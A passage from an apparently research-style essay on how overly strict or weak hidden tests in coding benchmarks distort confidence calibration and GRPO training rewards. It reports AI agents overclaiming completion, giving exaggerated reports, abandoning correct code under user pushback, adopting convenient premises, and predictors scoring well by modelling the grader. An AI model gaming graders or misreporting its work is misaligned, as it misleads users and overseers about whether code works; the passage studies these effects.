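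The threshold also depends on the penalties. Developers may reasonably penalize a false claim of success more heavily than a false admission of failure, since false claims of success are more common. If the penalty for a wrong "it works" is twice that for a wrong "it does not work", claiming success is worthwhile only when the probability of a pass label is above two-thirds. At p = 0.9, the rejection rate must then be below 26%, compared with 44% under equal penalties. Strict tests therefore do more damage to truthful claims when overclaiming is penalized more heavily.

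### Failure labels get worse as models get better

In this notation, the earlier formula for the share of failure labels that are false negatives is pf / (pf + 1 − p). Take a rejection rate of 10%:

| Probability that a solution is valid | Real failures per 100 solutions | Valid solutions rejected per 100 | Share of failure labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 5 | 9% |
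| 0.7 | 30 | 7 | 19% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 47% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 9.9 | 91% |

Real failures and wrongly rejected solutions are equally common when p, the share of solutions that are correct, equals 1/(1 + f), where f is the share of correct solutions that the tests reject. This gives p = 91% when f is 10% and 77% when f is 30%.

The formula also gives the probability that a solution works after a single failed test. If a model was 90% sure of its solution and the rejection rate is 10%, a failure should lower that estimate to 47%. At a rejection rate of 30%, it should fall only to 73%, so the code still probably works.

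The extreme case is a model that always writes valid code and correctly reports full confidence in it. If the hidden tests reject 10% of valid code, its truthful report of 1.0 has an expected Brier score of 0.10, while a report of 0.9 would get a better score of 0.09. The model looks overconfident even though every failure label it receives is wrong. In general, a truthful model looks overconfident by pf, where p is its reported probability that the code is valid and f is the rate at which the tests reject valid code.

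This assumes the rejection rate stays the same as models improve. Aggarwal and Hu list, for each of the 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified, how many tasks it solved and how many of its failed solutions passed the loosened tests. Assuming every solution that passed either set of tests was valid, the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked submissions compare as follows.

| Submissions | Solutions that were valid | Valid solutions rejected | Failure labels that were wrong |
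|---|---|---|---|
| Ten highest | 86% | 10% | 39% |
| Ten lowest | 81% | 11% | 32% |

The rejection rate is nearly the same for both groups, and the share of wrong failure labels is higher for the better submissions, as the formula predicts. Like the earlier estimates from the loosened tests, these figures are upper bounds. The 30 submissions are also close in strength, and the share varies a good deal between individual ones. It was 47% for the Atlassian submission, which tied for sixth place, and 33% for another that solved the same number of tasks.

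As models learn to solve the fair tasks, the remaining failures are increasingly concentrated in the strict ones. Aggarwal and Hu's two models flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 submissions solved, but only 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of the submissions solved.

The rejection rate could still change as models become more capable. It could fall if they have memorized more of a project's later code, or rise if they attempt harder tasks.

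### Predictable error and random error

Most theory about wrong labels treats them as random. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer is correct, so the error rate is constant among correct answers and among incorrect ones. Systematic errors also depend on the task and the particular answer, so a model can learn to trigger or avoid them.

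Rejecting valid solutions at random, at a constant rate, would be fairly harmless. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) surveys a problem with the same mathematics. A medical record lists the diseases that doctors have diagnosed, but a missing diagnosis doesn't show that the patient is healthy. Likewise, if invalid solutions never pass, a pass label proves that a solution is valid, but a solution labelled a failure may still be valid.

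Bekker and Davis show that if every positive case has the same chance of getting its label, the predictions rank solutions in the correct order, because a solution that is more likely to be valid is also more likely to pass. Under the same condition, dividing a prediction by the labelling rate gives the probability that the solution is valid. In the example, 0.63 / 0.7 gives 0.9.

Neither property survives when the rejection rate varies by task:

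| Solution | Chance it is valid | Task's rejection rate | Chance of a pass label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 50% | 0.45 |
| B | 0.60 | 5% | 0.57 |

The best-scoring predictor assigns B a higher probability, although A is much more likely to work. A developer who used these probabilities to decide which solution to review first would start with the wrong one.

Bekker and Davis describe one exception. If the chance of getting a label depends only on how likely a case is to be positive, and rises with it, the order stays the same. This would apply if only hard tasks had strict tests. Strict tests are more common on hard tasks, but Aggarwal and Hu's models also flagged them in 13% of the easiest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Two solutions that are equally likely to be valid can therefore have very different chances of passing.

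A predictor can gain a lot by working out which tasks are strict. Suppose a model's solutions are valid 90% of the time on every task. A quarter of the tasks have a rejection rate of 55% and the rest have none, which is close to the upper estimate for SWE-bench Verified. Here are three ways to report confidence:

| Way of reporting | Report on fair tasks | Report on strict tasks | Average Brier score |
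|---|---|---|---|
| State the chance that the code works | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.189 |
| Apply the same discount to every task | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.174 |
| Discount only the strict tasks | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.128 |

All three predictors use the same knowledge of the code. A uniform discount helps a little, but three-quarters of the possible improvement comes from telling strict tasks from fair ones. The third predictor has the best average score because it models the grader best, not because it judges its own code best. On strict tasks it reports 0.41 for code that has a 90% chance of working.

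How much of this a model could do depends on how clearly a task's text shows how strict its tests are. If an issue asks for "a clear error" without giving the wording, a test may demand a particular message. The project is another clue. Among the SWE-bench Pro tasks, Aggarwal and Hu's models flagged 46% of the 76 from Teleport, a tool for controlling access to servers, and 21% of the 91 from OpenLibrary, so a model could adjust its estimate from the repository's name alone.

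A task's difficulty is also evidence about whether its tests are faulty. In a sample of 512 SWE-Gym tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that 74% of those that Qwen3.5-9B never solved in eight attempts had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. This gap remained even though they had excluded many tasks with statements rated as underspecified before drawing the sample.

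Published results for judges of test quality overstate what a model could do when the tests are hidden, because those judges read the tests. *The Verification Horizon* evaluated an agent that judged whether a task's instructions were clear and whether its tests matched them. The agent's F1, which combines the share of its flags that were right with the share of cases it found, was 91% to 95% for clarity and 75% to 81% for the match, depending on the setup. Clarity was the easier judgment, and a model can assess it without the tests, but clear instructions can still come with strict tests, as in sympy-18199.

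The model can also base its prediction on the solution it wrote. The tests will either accept or reject that solution, so f describes the model's uncertainty about the tests. A model that has seen many pull requests from a project may have learned how its maintainers usually phrase a deprecation warning. Its f is then low if its solution uses that phrasing and high if it uses different wording, although the code works equally well.

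The labels alone cannot show whether a low prediction reflects doubt about the code or about the tests. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) makes this point about data where the labelling rate varies and is unknown, since a case without a label may be unlikely to be positive or unlikely to be labelled. A pass rate of 45% fits both a solution that is 90% likely to be valid, with tests that reject half of valid solutions, and one that is 45% likely to be valid, with perfect tests.

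Dividing by 1 − f therefore requires an outside estimate of f for each task, and errors in that estimate change the corrected probability. If the best report is 0.63 and the true value of f is 30%, an estimate of 20% gives a corrected probability of 0.79, and an estimate of 40% gives 1.05, which is impossible.

### Adding false positives

Hidden tests also pass some broken code. Let g be the probability that they pass an invalid solution. The chance of a pass label becomes

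s = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g = g + (1 − f − g)p

*Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) derives the same expression for any classifier with two classes and fixed error rates. With these errors, the best report ranges from g for code that is certainly broken to 1 − f for code that certainly works.

In Datacurve's small audit of SWE-bench Pro, f was roughly 24% and g roughly 8.5%. At those rates, a model that is 90% sure its code works should report 0.69, and one that is completely sure should report 0.76. A model that thinks its code has a 10% chance of working should report 0.15.

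False positives therefore reward overstating p when a solution is probably broken, while false negatives reward understating it when a solution is probably valid. The two effects cancel at p = g/(f + g), which is 26% for Datacurve's rates. Above that, the best-scoring report is lower than p. False positives also slightly lower the value of p above which truthfully saying "It works" is rewarded on average, from about 66% to 61%.

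If the two error rates are equal and below one half, the threshold returns to exactly 50%, so truthful yes or no statements still score best on average, but truthful probabilities do not. With both rates at 20%, a model that is 90% sure does best by reporting 74%. Olmin and Lindsten illustrate this with a small neural network trained to separate two groups of points. Flipping 20% of the training labels barely changed its accuracy on clean data (98.4%, against 99.2% without the flips), but made its probabilities clearly less certain.

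Capability affects the two errors in opposite ways. At Datacurve's rates, the shares of wrong labels would be:

| Probability that a solution is valid | Failure labels that are wrong | Pass labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10% | 21% |
| 0.6 | 28% | 7% |
| 0.9 | 70% | 1% |

Passes are less trustworthy than failures for a weak model, but the reverse is true for a strong one. False positives, where wrong code passes the tests, make a strong model's failure labels even less trustworthy because they remove some real failures from the pool.

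A predictor that estimates difficulty can also learn less about when tests will wrongly pass a solution than about when they will wrongly fail one. Zhang and colleagues found that between 19% and 36% of Qwen3.5-9B's passing solutions were wrong, whether it passed a task once in eight attempts or every time. But tests that reject correct fixes were far more common on the tasks it never solved.

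## Asking whether the code works and scoring whether the tests pass

A model can truthfully give different answers to "Does this solution resolve the task?" and "Will the hidden tests pass?" The model in the earlier example is 90% sure its code works, on a task whose tests reject 30% of valid solutions. It should answer 0.9 when asked whether the code works and 0.63 when asked whether the tests will pass. Researchers usually ask whether the code works, then score the answer by whether the tests pass.

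Tests can also pass when the code doesn't work. Yang and colleagues describe a session where an agent had to give the same database indexes to newly created, rebuilt and recovered tables. Two tests of the indexes passed, and the agent reported "All tasks complete." But its code stopped early on any table whose key already combined several columns, so such a table could still lack its indexes.

### Is it honest to predict the tests?

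One could defend a model that says 0.63 about code it is 90% sure of. The argument runs as follows:

1. A stated probability is honest if it matches the speaker's own estimate for the event it refers to.
2. The number a model gives after a coding task refers to the event that decides its score, which is passing the hidden tests.
3. The model's own estimate for that event is 0.63.
4. So the model is honest when it says 0.63.

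The third premise follows from the scoring formula, and the first is close to what people ordinarily mean by honesty. The second is true if the question was "Will the hidden tests pass?" but false if the question was whether the code works, because the wording of a question determines what the answer is about, even if the answer is scored by a rule the listener may never have heard of. A user who asks whether a crash is fixed and hears 0.63 will think there is a 37% chance of still having the crash, when the model's estimate is 10%.

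A researcher who knows how the scoring works can read the model's number as a forecast of whether its code will pass the hidden tests. But most users have no hidden tests for the change they requested, so for them the forecast would be about an event that can't happen.

A better defence, that the tests are evidence, doesn't work either. A failed test is a reason to doubt the code, but the chance of a failure is no reason to go below 90% beforehand, because the 90% already allows for what the tests might show. With these numbers there is a 63% chance of a pass, after which the code certainly works, and a 37% chance of a failure, after which it works with probability 73%. The average is 0.63 × 1 + 0.37 × 0.73 = 0.90.

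The argument is harder to dismiss when the model is unsure what the user wants. In scikit-learn-14520, a model that makes the `copy` parameter take effect may suspect the maintainers would rather remove it. If someone asks "Does this do what you think I wanted?", that doubt should lower the model's confidence that the answer is yes. Doubt about the wording of a warning that the hidden tests check should not lower it, because no user would call the code broken over that.

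### A study that asked about correctness

In their study of overconfidence, Kaddour and colleagues define the quantity of interest as the probability that an agent succeeds at the task. They asked reviewing agents to estimate "P(correct)", a question about the code, but took what they call the true success rate from SWE-bench Pro's hidden tests.

Agents gave estimates at several points for 100 randomly chosen tasks. Before any attempt, an agent read the issue and explored the repository without running code. During the attempt, another agent looked at the work after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, an agent reviewed the finished solution, and in a variant of this review, it was told to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The estimating agents had read-only access so that they could not see test results.

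| Model | Passed the hidden tests | Mean estimate before starting | Mean estimate on review | Mean estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 0.7 or higher, while 11% of those for successful attempts were below 0.3. The estimates also did little to separate passing solutions from failing ones. This is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen passing solution gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failing one, where 0.5 is guessing. When the models reviewed their solutions, the AUROC was 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.5. All three did slightly better before seeing any solution (0.62, 0.53 and 0.64), though with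 100 tasks the differences could be chance.

Estimates fell as the work went on. Claude Opus 4.5's estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which is below its pass rate. The estimates did little to distinguish attempts that later passed from those that later failed, since the two groups stayed within 5 percentage points of each other.

Looking for bugs gave the best-calibrated estimates, but cost about twice as much per task. In one OpenLibrary task, the ordinary reviewer gave 85% to a one-line change that added a search identifier to a list of fields. The bug-hunting agent gave it 25% because it noticed that another function would still leave the field out of the response. The solution failed. The agent had a reason to think the code didn't work, so its lower estimate was the right answer to the question it was asked.

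When told to find bugs, however, GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 11 points on passing solutions and 12 on failing ones. Lowering all estimates by about the same amount improves the score whenever a model's estimates are above its pass rate, whether the model overrates its code or the tests reject good code. The other two models lowered their estimates more on failing solutions than on passing ones (18 points against 5 for Gemini 3 Pro, 16 against 8 for Claude Opus 4.5). This suggests that they found real faults, but neither difference was statistically significant.

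Kaddour and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only coding, which has "objective success criteria (tests pass or fail)", unlike creative work, where calibration may not be well defined. They also worry that easily obtained measures used in other fields "may not capture true task success". Tests are objective in the sense that anyone who runs them gets the same result, but they may also fail to capture true success. *Confident and Wrong* distinguishes a reliable measure, which gives the same value on repeated runs, from a valid one, which measures what it is supposed to. It applies the distinction to agents that return the same wrong solution every time, but a test that requires the string "0-0-0" is also reliable and invalid.

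One of the paper's examples shows the difficulty. A task for the web browser qutebrowser involved a new dark-mode setting in its underlying engine. The agent that made its estimate before the attempt put the chance of success at 45%, mainly because it couldn't look up the setting's exact name. The reviewer of the finished code put it at 82%, but the solution failed the tests. Kaddour and colleagues describe the solution as incorrect. That may well be right, since the engine would ignore a wrong name, but the only evidence they give is that the solution failed.

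### How much of the gap wrong labels could explain

OpenAI's audit estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. If 30 of the 100 tasks were broken and every model had failed all 30 with valid solutions, the true success rates would be 30 points higher, at 65%, 52% and 57%. The models' estimates on review would still be too high, but by 8, 25 and 4 points rather than 38, 55 and 34.

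So under these assumptions wrong labels cannot account for all of the gap, although they could account for most of it for GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5. Both assumptions about the models' attempts are extreme, because models do pass some broken tasks, and code that fails a broken task can still be wrong. If each model had passed the broken tasks as often as the other tasks, the ceilings would be about 55%, 45% and 49%.

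The 30% figure is less certain. OpenAI reviewed only tasks that an automated filter had flagged, and Aggarwal and Hu flagged 35% of the benchmark with a stricter standard. At 35%, the ceiling for Claude Opus 4.5 is 62%, just above its mean estimate of 61%. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 731 tasks and repaired or dropped 480 of them. It lists 156 mainly for requirements that the instructions omitted or contradicted, and another 247 for faults in the grading software or environment. Together these are 55% of the benchmark, and adding 55 points would raise every model's ceiling to at least its mean estimate. But many of those repairs only narrowed which tests the software ran, and the faults they fixed may not have caused any solution to fail.

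Sampling adds more uncertainty. For the gap on these 100 tasks, the pass rates are exact but the number of broken tasks is unknown. If 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, a random sample of 100 would usually contain between 22 and 38 broken ones, which moves each ceiling by up to 8 points either way. With 38, the ceiling for GPT-5.2-Codex is 73%, the same as its mean estimate. For SWE-bench Pro as a whole, the pass rates are uncertain too, with 95% intervals of about 26% to 45% for GPT-5.2-Codex, 15% to 31% for Gemini 3 Pro and 19% to 36% for Claude Opus 4.5.

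Weak tests have the opposite effect, so some of the solutions that passed were wrong. Leaving out the tasks whose main fault is weak tests lowers the 30% to about 24%. Aggarwal and Hu cite a project, SWE-ABS, whose strengthened tests rejected about 20% of the previously passing solutions from leading submissions to SWE-bench Verified. A few of those rejections may have been unfair, and the figure comes from another benchmark, but it gives a rough idea of how many passes were wrong.

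| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean estimate on review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Pass rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Ceiling with 30% of tasks broken | 65% | 52% | 57% |
| Ceiling without tasks whose tests are only weak (24%) | 59% | 46% | 51% |
| The same, if 20% of passes were wrong | 52% | 42% | 46% |

These figures are still upper limits. In Datacurve's audit of SWE-bench Pro, the tests rejected 24% of valid solutions and passed 8.5% of invalid ones. Correcting each pass rate for these errors gives a likelier estimate of the share of valid solutions, which is 39% for GPT-5.2-Codex, 20% for Gemini 3 Pro and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. The corrections are small because the two kinds of error nearly cancel at these pass rates. Datacurve's audit was small, so its error rates could be well off, but most of the overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues found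 is probably real.

The same reasoning gives a different result for a strong model. If 90% of its solutions were valid and it reported 90% confidence in each, it would pass 69% of the tasks at Datacurve's rates and appear overconfident by 21 points, entirely because of labelling errors. Repeating the study with current models on the uncorrected benchmark would probably produce a similar effect. The choice of tasks can increase it. *Self-Attribution Bias* uses SWE-bench issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, and strict tests are more common among tasks that models fail.

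### A verifier calibrated to the tests

Some developers train a separate model to judge solutions. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) describes one that reads the full record of an agent's work and the resulting code change, without running any tests. The prompt ends by asking whether the assistant resolved the user's initial request. The model answers yes or no, and its score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no". During training, the correct answer was "yes" if the solution passed the fail-to-pass tests.

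Shum and colleagues measured calibration by sorting scores into ten bins, comparing the average score in each bin with the share of solutions that passed, and averaging the differences, with more weight on fuller bins. The average difference for SWE-RM was about 0.05 on solutions by two Qwen coding models, against 0.22 and 0.28 for an earlier verifier. SWE-RM's scores are therefore well calibrated to passing the hidden tests of SWE-bench Verified, so about 70% of solutions scored 0.7 pass. The prompt asks whether a solution resolves the user's request, and the share that do could be higher or lower.

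The gap between the chance that code works and the chance that it passes the tests can be larger than the calibration error. One of the two Qwen models passes the tests on 51.6% of the tasks. If the tests reject 13% of valid solutions, the upper estimate for this benchmark, and never pass an invalid one, then about 59% of its solutions are valid. A verifier perfectly calibrated to the tests would understate the chance that the code works by almost 8 percentage points on average. Shum and colleagues could not have detected this, because they also measured calibration with hidden tests.

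They knew that the tests were noisy. They dropped tasks that no attempt had solved, which they say typically have unfair tests or underspecified descriptions, and argue that a large and diverse dataset lets the verifier learn a "denoised and generalized correctness signal". Dropping those tasks should help, but it also removes hard, fair ones and can leave in tasks with bad tests. In SWE-Gym, about a fifth of the tasks that a model solved only sometimes had a test that rejects correct fixes. The argument about size is weaker, because more data averages out luck in individual labels but doesn't correct an average that is too low. If 90% of solutions are valid and the tests reject 30% of those, even a million examples would move the verifier's estimate towards 0.63 instead of 0.9.

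This matters most where there are no tests. *AutoRefine* (2026) calibrated language-model judges on a training set of 127 code changes from a company's repository, using test results as labels, partly so that the judges could score similar changes that have no tests. A developer can only take the score for such a change as the chance that the change is good. The judges also compare each change with the one the company shipped. Tests written alongside the shipped change may share its arbitrary choices, so a judge could learn to prefer solutions that make the same choices, even when those choices don't affect whether the code works.

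A verifier that picks among several attempts has the same bias. SWE-RM raised the pass rate of one Qwen model from 51.6% to 62.0% by choosing the best of 32 attempts at each task. Some of that gain may come from choosing, among several working solutions, the one the tests happen to accept. Its advantage is smaller on newer models. In *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), SWE-RM chose among eight attempts by Nemotron 3 Ultra, and 61.6% of its choices passed, compared with 58.6% for a random choice and 76.2% for a perfect one.

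### Asking both questions

The simplest way to make the question match the label is to ask only whether the hidden tests will pass. A model that gives a probability of 0.63 is then both honest and well calibrated. But that probability is of little use to someone deciding whether to accept the code.

A model could instead give two probabilities, one that the code works and one that the tests pass. For pylint-4551, where the tests import functions not named in the issue, good answers might be 0.95 and 0.05. The model could then account for strict tests without lowering its estimate that the code works. Benchmark maintainers could also use large gaps between the two numbers to find tasks whose tests may be unfair.

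Developers can use the test results to score only the model's forecast of whether the tests will pass. To score its statement about whether the code works, they need a label that doesn't depend on the disputed tests, such as a careful human review, and those labels are scarce. Leaving that statement unscored doesn't directly train the model to get it right. Training on the test forecast might also change how the model describes its code, because both answers come from the same network.

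No published study appears to have asked models to estimate both the probability that a solution works and the probability that it passes the hidden tests. The experiment would be fairly easy to run, because Aggarwal and Hu have already sorted tasks into those with and without overly specific tests. If a model distinguishes the two questions, its estimate for the tests should be much lower on tasks with overly specific tests, while its estimate for the code should be lower only to the extent that those tasks are harder.

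The closest work is on honesty in general. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the models that OpenAI trained to confess seldom failed to admit misbehavior. But a separate reward for honesty still depends on correct labels. If developers checked a confession of "my code does not work" against overly specific tests, they would reward some false confessions.

*Split Personality Training* also offers a possible solution to the shared-network problem. It trains honest reporting into an add-on that is switched off while the model does its main work, so training the add-on can't affect that work. The same page describes an earlier method in which models trained to admit mistakes on simple factual questions also admitted to hidden objectives in adversarial tests. If honesty carries over that well, developers could train it on questions with certain answers instead of relying on coding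 labels. It is unknown whether it would carry over to claims that code works.

### Stating the assumed reading

The model can instead state which interpretation it assumed, as it should for scikit-learn-14520. A maintainer who wanted to remove the parameter would then see the mismatch at once.

A scorer can treat such a report fairly by counting it only when its condition holds. The model in the earlier example is 95% sure that its code does what reading A requires and 50% sure that the tests encode A. Its best single estimate of the probability that the tests pass is about 0.48, which has an expected Brier score of about 0.25. If it instead answers "0.95, assuming A", the expected score is about 0.05 when the tests encode A, and the answer isn't scored otherwise. The model does best by giving its true confidence in the code under A, since cases where it guessed the wrong reading no longer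 count against it.

This requires someone to decide which reading of the task the tests encode. A model could also game the scoring by making a very narrow assumption, such as that the user only cares about the exact example in the issue, so that failures would rarely count against it. The scorer would have to reject assumptions that a reasonable reader of the task wouldn't make.

That check matters because agents adopt convenient premises. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that first considered applying new data only to the fields that had failed, which would have met the requirement. It then chose a different approach to preserve a certain error, though the task didn't ask for this. The result was acceptable under the agent's own premise. If the agent had written the premise down, the user could have rejected it, but the code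 would still have been wrong.

*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) provides the best evidence that detailed reports help. Before reading the user's reply, agents wrote a private list of the main claims about their work, each with a confidence and supporting evidence, or a note that they hadn't checked it. When the user wrongly complained about a correct code change, agents with ordinary instructions broke working code in 9% to 28% of cases on one benchmark, depending on the model. With the list, the figure was 0% for four of the five Gemini models and 0.23% for the other. Writing the same list after reading the complaint helped very little.

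The experiment shows that a model can keep track of which parts of its work it has checked, and that this is more useful than one overall impression. It doesn't show that users benefit from stated assumptions or that strict tests do less damage, because Bui's lists are private notes and the benchmark's own grading decides whether each requirement holds.

Users would need to see the assumptions. *SWE-Clar* (2026), which tests how agents handle incomplete requirements, includes an instruction to choose a reasonable implementation where details are missing and to "honestly identify anything unfinished". An agent could follow this without mentioning a choice it made, because it would regard that part as finished. Agents may also have learned to leave out such choices. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that graders in training may prefer a report that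 claims completeness to one that admits gaps, which could explain exaggerated reports.

Having a model state its assumptions would help less when tests are overly specific than when descriptions are ambiguous. A model that repairs pyreverse has no reason to report that it assumed nobody would import a function called `get_annotation`. It makes hundreds of choices like that in any sizable change, and listing them all would hide the few that a user needs to see.

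## How training on wrong labels rewards guessing the grader

When developers use hidden test results as a training reward, a wrong label affects the model's later outputs as well as one score, because training makes a model more likely to produce outputs like the ones that earned a reward. The effect depends on how the model's other attempts at the same task turned out.

### How GRPO compares attempts

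Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. The model makes several independent attempts at one task, and the hidden tests give each attempt a reward r of 0 or 1. GRPO then calculates each attempt's advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than the group:

A = (r − μ) / σ

μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely, and the effect grows with the size of the advantage. Some variants leave out the division by σ, which changes the size of the update but not its direction.

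The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so their effects on anything all the attempts did alike roughly cancel. The model learns mainly from what separates the passing attempts from the failing ones. If every attempt passes or every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

Hard tasks often fail to produce mixed groups. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen calculate in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) that if each of eight attempts has a 10% chance of passing, 43% of groups will contain only passes or only failures. The figure is 66% at a 5% chance and under 1% at a 50% chance.

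### Eight attempts at one pandas task

In pandas-53409, the task about deprecating raw JSON text, the issue doesn't suggest wording for the warning, but the hidden test requires two particular sentences. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on this and other SWE-Gym tasks and examined one group of eight attempts at pandas-53409.

All eight attempts added the warning. The two that passed also reproduced a sentence from the version that the pandas maintainers merged: "To read from a literal string, wrap it in a 'StringIO' object." Four others failed only the test that checks the wording. The remaining two failed at least one other test.

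The average reward was 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation was √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.43. The table compares the resulting advantages with those the group would have had if the tests had also accepted the four fixes that failed only on the warning.

| Attempts | Advantage as graded | Advantage if the four had passed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 with the upstream sentence | +1.73 | +0.58 |
| 4 that failed only the warning test | −0.58 | +0.58 |
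| 2 that failed another test | −0.58 | −1.73 |

As graded, the update discourages the four apparently working fixes exactly as much as the two broken ones. Every attempt added a warning, so the update's effects on adding one largely cancel, and the upstream sentence distinguishes the two passing attempts from the rest. With the labels in the last column, the sentence would make no difference, and the model would learn from the two attempts that had another fault.

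The four fixes in the table may not all have been valid. In the two training runs for which Zhang and colleagues kept detailed records, the model met this task six times and made 48 attempts. Eight passed the tests, and 15 others failed only the warning test. When the researchers removed the check on the message, 11 of those 15 passed. At that rate, about three of the four fixes would have been valid.

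The model had passed this task in two of eight attempts before this training, so it could already produce the sentence. The model may have remembered the sentence from a later release of pandas or guessed it from the project's other warnings, and the reward is the same in both cases.

### An audit that ran alternative fixes

Whether groups like this matter depends on how many training tasks have such tests. Zhang and colleagues' audit of SWE-Gym gives an estimate. They counted a test as faulty only if it rejected an alternative fix that an agent had written and run, and they released the tasks that passed the audit as SWE-Gym-Verified.

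Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, rated every assertion in the fail-to-pass tests. When both could name a reasonable fix that the tests would reject, each wrote its own fix and ran it. When they disagreed or were unsure, each also reviewed the other's fix, and then they debated the case. This longer procedure covered 374 tasks and cleared 171 that had initially looked suspect.

The audit found that 1,091 tasks, the 55% already mentioned, have a test that rejects correct fixes. In 810 of these, alternative fixes written separately by the two models failed the same test. The audit seems to have missed few faults, since a check of 79 randomly chosen tasks that it had cleared found faults in only two.

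The audit may have found too many faults. PAIChecker's human annotators had marked 726 of the tasks as having tests or fixes that go beyond the issue. The audit found faults in 82% of those, but also in 37% of the 1,149 tasks that the annotators had not marked. The annotators probably missed some of the faults in the unmarked tasks, because they judged each task as a whole and didn't run alternative fixes. In other cases the models may have accepted unreasonable fixes, since usually only the model that wrote a fix judged whether it was reasonable.

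In the sample of 512 tasks with their original descriptions and tests, 74% of the tasks that Qwen3.5-9B never solved were faulty, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Including the faulty tasks that the researchers repaired raises these figures to 83% and 28%.

The models that rated the tests never saw how often Qwen3.5-9B passed, so they could not have rated tests as bad just because it failed them. The gap also remains in the verdicts that both models confirmed (68% versus 13%) and in the human annotators' labels (61% versus 21%). *The Verification Horizon* reports a similar pattern in another collection, where tasks that a Qwen model never solved were much more often low quality.

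Some tasks look unsolvable only because eight attempts are too few. Zhang and colleagues made 16 more attempts, each with a larger budget, at the tasks that the model had never solved. Of the tasks that stayed unsolved, 79% were faulty, compared with 34% of those the model now solved at least once.

### Which wrong labels reach the model

A common precaution is to drop tasks that the model never solves. This removes almost none of the harm because these tasks, though mostly faulty, rarely produce a mixed group.

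In three training runs on the original 512 tasks, the model worked through 3,840 groups, of which 2,365 were mixed. The table shows where the mixed groups came from.

| Tasks | Share of tasks | Share of mixed groups |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty, never solved before training (57) | 11.1% | 0.9% |
| Faulty, sometimes solved (85) | 16.6% | 19.5% |
| All others (370) | 72.3% | 79.6% |

Dropping the never-solved tasks would remove 40% of the faulty tasks but only 4% of the mixed groups that faulty tasks produce. To check this, Zhang and colleagues replaced the never-solved tasks with ones that the model sometimes solved and trained on the new set. Faulty tasks still supplied 19.9% of the mixed groups. In the unfiltered runs, their share was 19.5%, or 12.2% counting only the verdicts that both models confirmed.

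A mixed group on a faulty task doesn't always penalize a valid solution, because the failing attempts may be broken as well. To measure how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues removed the disputed checks and reran the failed attempts. They could remove every disputed check on 20 of the 85 tasks in the middle row. Of the 515 failed attempts on those tasks, 153 (30%) then passed, and 26 of the 49 mixed groups contained at least one of these 153. If the other faulty tasks behaved the same way, about a tenth of all mixed groups would have penalized a fix that failed only on a disputed check.

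Even a never-solved task can occasionally produce a mixed group, as moto-5137 did. The user had asked for long lists of accounts to be split into pages, but the tests also required paging for lists of organizational units. In the two runs with detailed records, the model made 40 attempts at the task, in five groups. Thirty of them did what the issue asked and failed only the test for organizational units. In four groups, every attempt failed. In the fifth, one attempt also added paging for organizational units and passed. Its advantage was +2.65, against −0.38 for each of the other seven, so the only behaviour that training rewarded on this task was doing more than the user had asked.

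Rewarding each attempt for the share of target tests it passes, as Mehta and colleagues did, would reduce the effect of such errors. An attempt at moto-5137 that did only what the issue asked would then get a higher reward than one that did nothing useful, though still a lower reward than one that changed both operations.

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction for wrong answer keys in mathematics. A wrong answer in the key only wastes attempts if the model never gives it, but if the model sometimes does, training rewards that answer and makes the model more likely to give it. Overly specific tests are milder in one respect, because the fix they reward also works, but they penalize other working fixes.

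### What happened when the labels improved

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether better labels produce a better model. They built sets of 512 tasks and trained the same model on each set three times, for 80 steps. The original and audited sets had nearly the same average difficulty and shared 314 tasks. The audit improved the task set mostly by replacing faulty tasks, since only 42 tasks in the audited set had repaired descriptions.

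They tested the trained models on tasks from SWE-bench Verified and the corrected version of SWE-bench Pro. None of the tasks came from a repository in the training data.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro V2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model before training) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |

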